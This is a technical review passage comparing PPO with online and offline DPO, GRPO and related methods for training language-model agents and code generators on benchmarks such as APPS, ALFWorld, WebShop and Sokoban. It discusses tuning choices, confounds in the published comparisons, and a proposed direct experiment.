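PPO weights actions by their advantages. Normalising the advantages means subtracting the batch's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that the size of an update doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards. Normalisation recovered most of the performance lost on APPS, but it only returned the score on introductory problems to its level at the start of training. Larger batches then raised that score clearly above its starting level.

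Batch size should matter most when success is rare. If 1% of programs are correct, a batch of 64 has a 53% chance of containing no correct program, compared with 0.6% for a batch of 512, the size Xu and colleagues normally used.

The third change updates the reference model slowly, using a running average of the policy's weights. Xu and colleagues argue that a fixed reference keeps the policy too close to the starting model on hard tasks. Many online DPO loops also update their reference model.

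On CodeContests, basic PPO raised the share of problems solved within ten attempts from 0.9% to 4.3%, but lowered the share solved within 1,000 attempts from 12.0% to 7.7%, a loss that a test of only ten attempts would not have shown. The model probably became more reliable on a few problems but lost the variety it needed to solve others.

### Household tasks, where PPO failed

Song and colleagues ran PPO on multi-turn agents as a baseline for ETO, which applies DPO to whole runs. Both methods started from the same imitation-trained Llama-2-7B agent. On familiar ALFWorld tasks, PPO lowered the average reward from 60.0 to 22.1 out of 100, while ETO raised it to 68.6. On new tasks, PPO lowered the average from 67.2 to 29.1.

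PPO did less harm where the environment gives partial credit. In ScienceWorld, the average reward fell from 67.4 to 59.4 on familiar tasks and from 53.0 to 51.7 on new ones. On WebShop, the reward rose from 63.1 to 64.2, while ETO reached 67.4. Song and colleagues attribute the poor results to the inherent instability of reinforcement learning, especially with ALFWorld's all-or-nothing reward.

Rare success can't explain the drop, though, because the agent completed 60% of the familiar tasks before PPO began. Even a batch of 64 runs would have contained about 38 successes. The agent's success rate then fell to 22%, so it lost skills it already had. Basic PPO caused a similar decline on introductory APPS problems, where normalisation and larger batches fixed it. Song and colleagues don't report the settings for their PPO runs, so readers can't check whether they used either. Poor tuning seems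 the most likely cause, but this is a guess.

ETO also had more information than PPO. After the imitation stage, PPO learned only from the agent's own attempts, while nearly all of ETO's pairs included an expert run. Song and colleagues' only experiment without expert runs didn't include PPO. Their ALFWorld result therefore shows that DPO with expert runs beat one untuned or poorly documented version of PPO, but not how DPO would have done with pairs made only from the agent's own attempts.

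### PPO on the same tasks a year later

*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) introduced GiGPO, which compares actions taken from identical states, and included PPO as a baseline. The agents started from ordinary Qwen2.5 chat models and trained without expert runs. A successful run earned 10 and a failed one 0, with a penalty of 0.1 for each invalid action. The figures are percentage success rates, averaged over three training runs.

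| Training | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1 | 14.8 | 5.2 | 7.8 |
| PPO | 54.4 | 80.4 | 51.5 | 68.7 |
| GRPO | 72.8 | 77.6 | 56.8 | 66.1 |
| GiGPO | 86.1 | 90.2 | 67.4 | 75.2 |

So PPO can learn ALFWorld from its binary reward. It raised the 7B model's success rate from 2.8% to 80.3% on tasks that involve cooling an object and putting it somewhere, such as the lettuce task. Training raised the 1.5B model's success rate on tasks that involve moving two objects from 0% to 47.4%. Training on a mixture of tasks probably helped, because the agent could first learn to find and carry objects on the easier ones.

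Several things made the task easier for this PPO agent than for Song and colleagues' agent. It used Qwen2.5, a newer model than the Llama 2 they used. Its prompt listed every command the simulator would accept at each step, while their ALFWorld prompt gave only general patterns, such as "open" followed by the name of a container. The agents also made 19,200 runs, with 128 per update for 150 updates. ETO explored each of its 3,321 ALFWorld training tasks only once, though it also had an expert run for each.

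Gao and colleagues' rerun of ETO is a closer comparison because it also used Qwen2.5-7B. Their ETO agent, which learned from GPT-4o's runs both by imitation and in preference pairs, scored 77.9 on new ALFWorld tasks. PPO scored 80.4% without expert runs, which is about the same given a spread of 2.7 points between training runs. The prompts and possibly the test tasks differed, so this comparison doesn't show which method is better. But the 46-point gap from 2024 doesn't reliably show what PPO can do.

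Several later papers repeat these PPO scores, which can make a single measurement per model and task look like broader evidence. *GAGPO* (2026) takes them from the GiGPO paper. *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also copies PPO scores from earlier work and treats them as reference points, not as a matched comparison. Identical figures appear in *Depth Before Breadth* (2026) and *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026).

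The second of those papers reran GRPO and GiGPO with the 1.5B model on ALFWorld and got 75.8% and 85.5%. These results are close to the original figures, which suggests that the set-up is reproducible, although the paper did not rerun PPO. In the iStar experiments, PPO reached 78.2% on WebShop with a 7B model, higher than in the GiGPO paper.

### PPO where GRPO breaks down

In *Turn-PPO*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested PPO on WebShop and on a text version of Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle. They also tested a version of PPO that treats the agent's whole response in a turn as a single action. The figures are average rewards, on a different scale for each task.

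| Task and model | GRPO | Ordinary PPO | Turn-level PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B without reasoning | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B with reasoning | Crashed | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-3B | Crashed | 1.93 | 2.29 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-7B | Crashed | 2.90 | 3.74 |

Ordinary PPO did about as well as GRPO where GRPO trained successfully, and it kept working where GRPO crashed. In the WebShop case that crashed, Li and colleagues tried to prevent the crash by dropping the division by the standard deviation, removing the KL penalty, and using more tasks with fewer attempts at each. The last change delayed the crash a little, but none prevented it.

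In ordinary PPO, the value function makes an estimate at every token. Each token within a response changes the situation only slightly, but a whole web page arrives between responses, and Li and colleagues argue that this mixture of small and large changes makes the estimates inaccurate. Their turn-level version makes one estimate per turn, after the agent has read the new page, and gives all the tokens in the response the same weight. It also clips whole responses, so it skips a turn if the policy has changed too much there.

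Using turns as the unit also makes PPO less sensitive to $\lambda$ and the discount factor. In ordinary PPO, training diverged unless both were exactly 1. With turns, a discount factor of 0.99 and $\lambda = 0.9$ worked well. At these values, the final reward in a ten-turn run still contributes to the first turn's weight with a factor of $(0.99 \times 0.9)^9$, or about 35%.

PPO did best with one attempt per task and as many different tasks as possible, which seems to help the value function generalise. In one of Li and colleagues' configurations, a batch of 32 runs covered 32 tasks under PPO and two under GRPO.

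Some of their tuning advice conflicts with earlier experience. They found that training can stall or diverge unless the value function's learning rate is five to ten times the policy's. The GiGPO paper's PPO used a ratio of ten, but Xu and colleagues got their good results with a ratio of one half. The right ratio evidently depends on the task or the implementation, so developers still have to search for it.

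Search agents show a similar pattern. Deng and colleagues, who studied how GRPO collapses in these agents, note that PPO remained comparatively stable in earlier ones such as Search-R1. They add that the usual explanations for GRPO's collapse don't account for PPO's robustness. Their observation about PPO's stability comes from other people's experiments, so it is weaker evidence than Li and colleagues' direct comparison.

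PPO still takes some care to set up for agents. *T²PO* (2026), which also uses PPO as a baseline, starts every method from a model fine-tuned on successful runs and penalises badly formatted output to keep training stable.

### Small-scale results against PPO

Online DPO beat PPO in a study where both used the same judge. In *D2PO*, Singhal, Lambert and colleagues (2024) made up four single-turn tasks with a known true reward. The model had to write a short text with many different nouns, use as many words as possible from a list of 30, write text to which a large model assigns a much higher probability than a small one does, or work out an arithmetic expression step by step. They trained a reward model once, on 50,000 pairs with correct verdicts, and used it both to rank pairs of outputs for online DPO and to score outputs for PPO. The table shows the final true reward (higher is better).

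| Task | Offline DPO | PPO | Online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different nouns | 12 | 24.9 | 33.2 |
| Listed words | 6.9 | 6.7 | 7.8 |
| Large model against small | 0.08 | −0.20 | 0.22 |
| Arithmetic | −17.1 | −13.2 | −3.5 |

In Singhal and colleagues' experiments, the policy wrote both outputs in every online pair, which avoids the confound in the APPS experiments. But the models were small, with 125 million parameters for three of the tasks and 1.3 billion for arithmetic. Singhal and colleagues describe their PPO as basic, and they used batches of 64, the size at which Xu and colleagues' PPO performed badly. The rewards were also graded, so the result provides little evidence about tasks where nearly every attempt scores zero.

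The reward model also became less accurate at judging new pairs as online DPO changed the policy's outputs, and on some tasks it was at times no better than chance. Online DPO may have outperformed PPO partly because it ignores the size of these unreliable scores. Singhal and colleagues' own method, D2PO, keeps the reward model accurate by regularly training it on new, correctly labelled pairs, so it needs labels throughout training.

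They also tried ranking the policy's outputs by its own log-probabilities instead of using a separate judge, with a few correct verdicts mixed in. Training failed to converge on nouns and arithmetic and went poorly on the listed words. It did best on the task that compares a large model with a small one. The true reward in that task is a difference between two models' log-probabilities, like DPO's implicit reward, so this success probably wouldn't carry over to an agent's tasks.

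Tanna and Jindal (2026), in *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal*, trained models with 3 to 7 billion parameters to answer medical exam questions in a few words. PPO's loss exploded by step 31 in all four configurations they tried. They attribute this to a sparse reward, by which they mean one score from a judge model for each whole answer. Success was not rare, since the untrained models already got 40% to 57% of the answers exactly right.

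The batch size was 1, which would make any gradient estimate extremely noisy, and Tanna and Jindal restrict their conclusion to this set-up. Their judge's formula is also odd because it measures how concentrated the judge's probabilities are over scores from 0 to 5, so an answer gets full marks when the judge is certain it deserves a 0.

DPO did finish training in the same study, but on fixed pairs of a correct answer and a randomly chosen wrong one. The pairs came from labelled exam questions, and none of the study's results test online DPO. DPO produced fewer exact matches than imitation on Phi-3-mini (60.0% against 68.0%) and Qwen2.5-7B (63.0% against 77.5%), but more on Llama-3.2-3B (64.0% against 57.0%). GRPO beat imitation on the two smaller models and collapsed on Qwen2.5-7B.

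### The comparison that is missing

The table groups the main results by what a developer of label-free agents would want to know. "Winners" are the chosen outputs in DPO's pairs.

| Study and task | Reward | Origin of winners | Starting model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, introductory APPS (single-turn) | Tests, 10 or 0 | Policy, or dataset where the policy had no correct program | Fine-tuned Code Llama 34B | Before 38.6%, iterative DPO 34.2%, PPO 44.4% |
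| Xu and colleagues, safe dialogue (single-turn) | Learned reward model | Policy | Fine-tuned Llama 2 7B | Equally safe; PPO more helpful |
| Song and colleagues, ALFWorld (multi-turn) | Simulator, 1 or 0 | Almost always an expert | Imitation-trained Llama 2 7B | Before 60.0, DPO 68.6, PPO 22.1 |
| Singhal and colleagues, different nouns (single-turn) | Learned reward model | Policy | OPT-125M | Online DPO 33.2, PPO 24.9 |
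| Tanna and Jindal, medical questions (single-turn) | Judge's score for PPO | Correct answers from the dataset | Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters | Offline DPO mixed; PPO diverged |
| *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, ALFWorld (multi-turn) | Simulator, 10 or 0 | No DPO | Qwen2.5-7B chat model | Before 14.8%, PPO 80.4% |
| Li and colleagues, Sokoban (multi-turn) | Mainly at the end of the run | No DPO | Qwen2.5-7B | PPO 2.90, turn-level PPO 3.74, GRPO crashed |

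None of these studies compares fully online DPO with well-tuned PPO on multi-turn agents trained without labels, though others may have. Of the studies in the table, only Song and colleagues ran both methods on an agent, but they used expert examples as the preferred responses for DPO and did not document their PPO settings.

GRPO offers some indirect evidence. On single-turn mathematics, online DPO and GRPO scored within about a point of each other, and on fresh pairs their first updates point in the same direction. If they also behave alike when training agents, GRPO's mixed results against PPO suggest how online DPO would compare. In the GiGPO paper, GRPO matched PPO at 7B, within the spread between training runs, and scored 18 points higher on ALFWorld at 1.5B. All methods used the same settings, so tuning PPO for the smaller model might have closed some of that gap. In Sokoban and in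 search agents, GRPO broke down while PPO kept learning. Online DPO on whole runs could well break down there too, since it penalises failed runs in the same way.

A direct comparison of online DPO and PPO would not be hard to run. In the GiGPO experiments, the agent already makes eight attempts at each of 16 tasks per update, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Online DPO could use the same attempts, pairing one success with one failure for every task that has both. At the starting success rates, that gives at most about 12 pairs per update for the 7B model and about five for the 1.5B model, so training could begin without expert demonstrations. PPO should get the same total number of attempts, spread over more tasks, and both methods should get the same amount of tuning. Each method would also need several training runs, because scores for the same method in these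 experiments often vary by three to five points.
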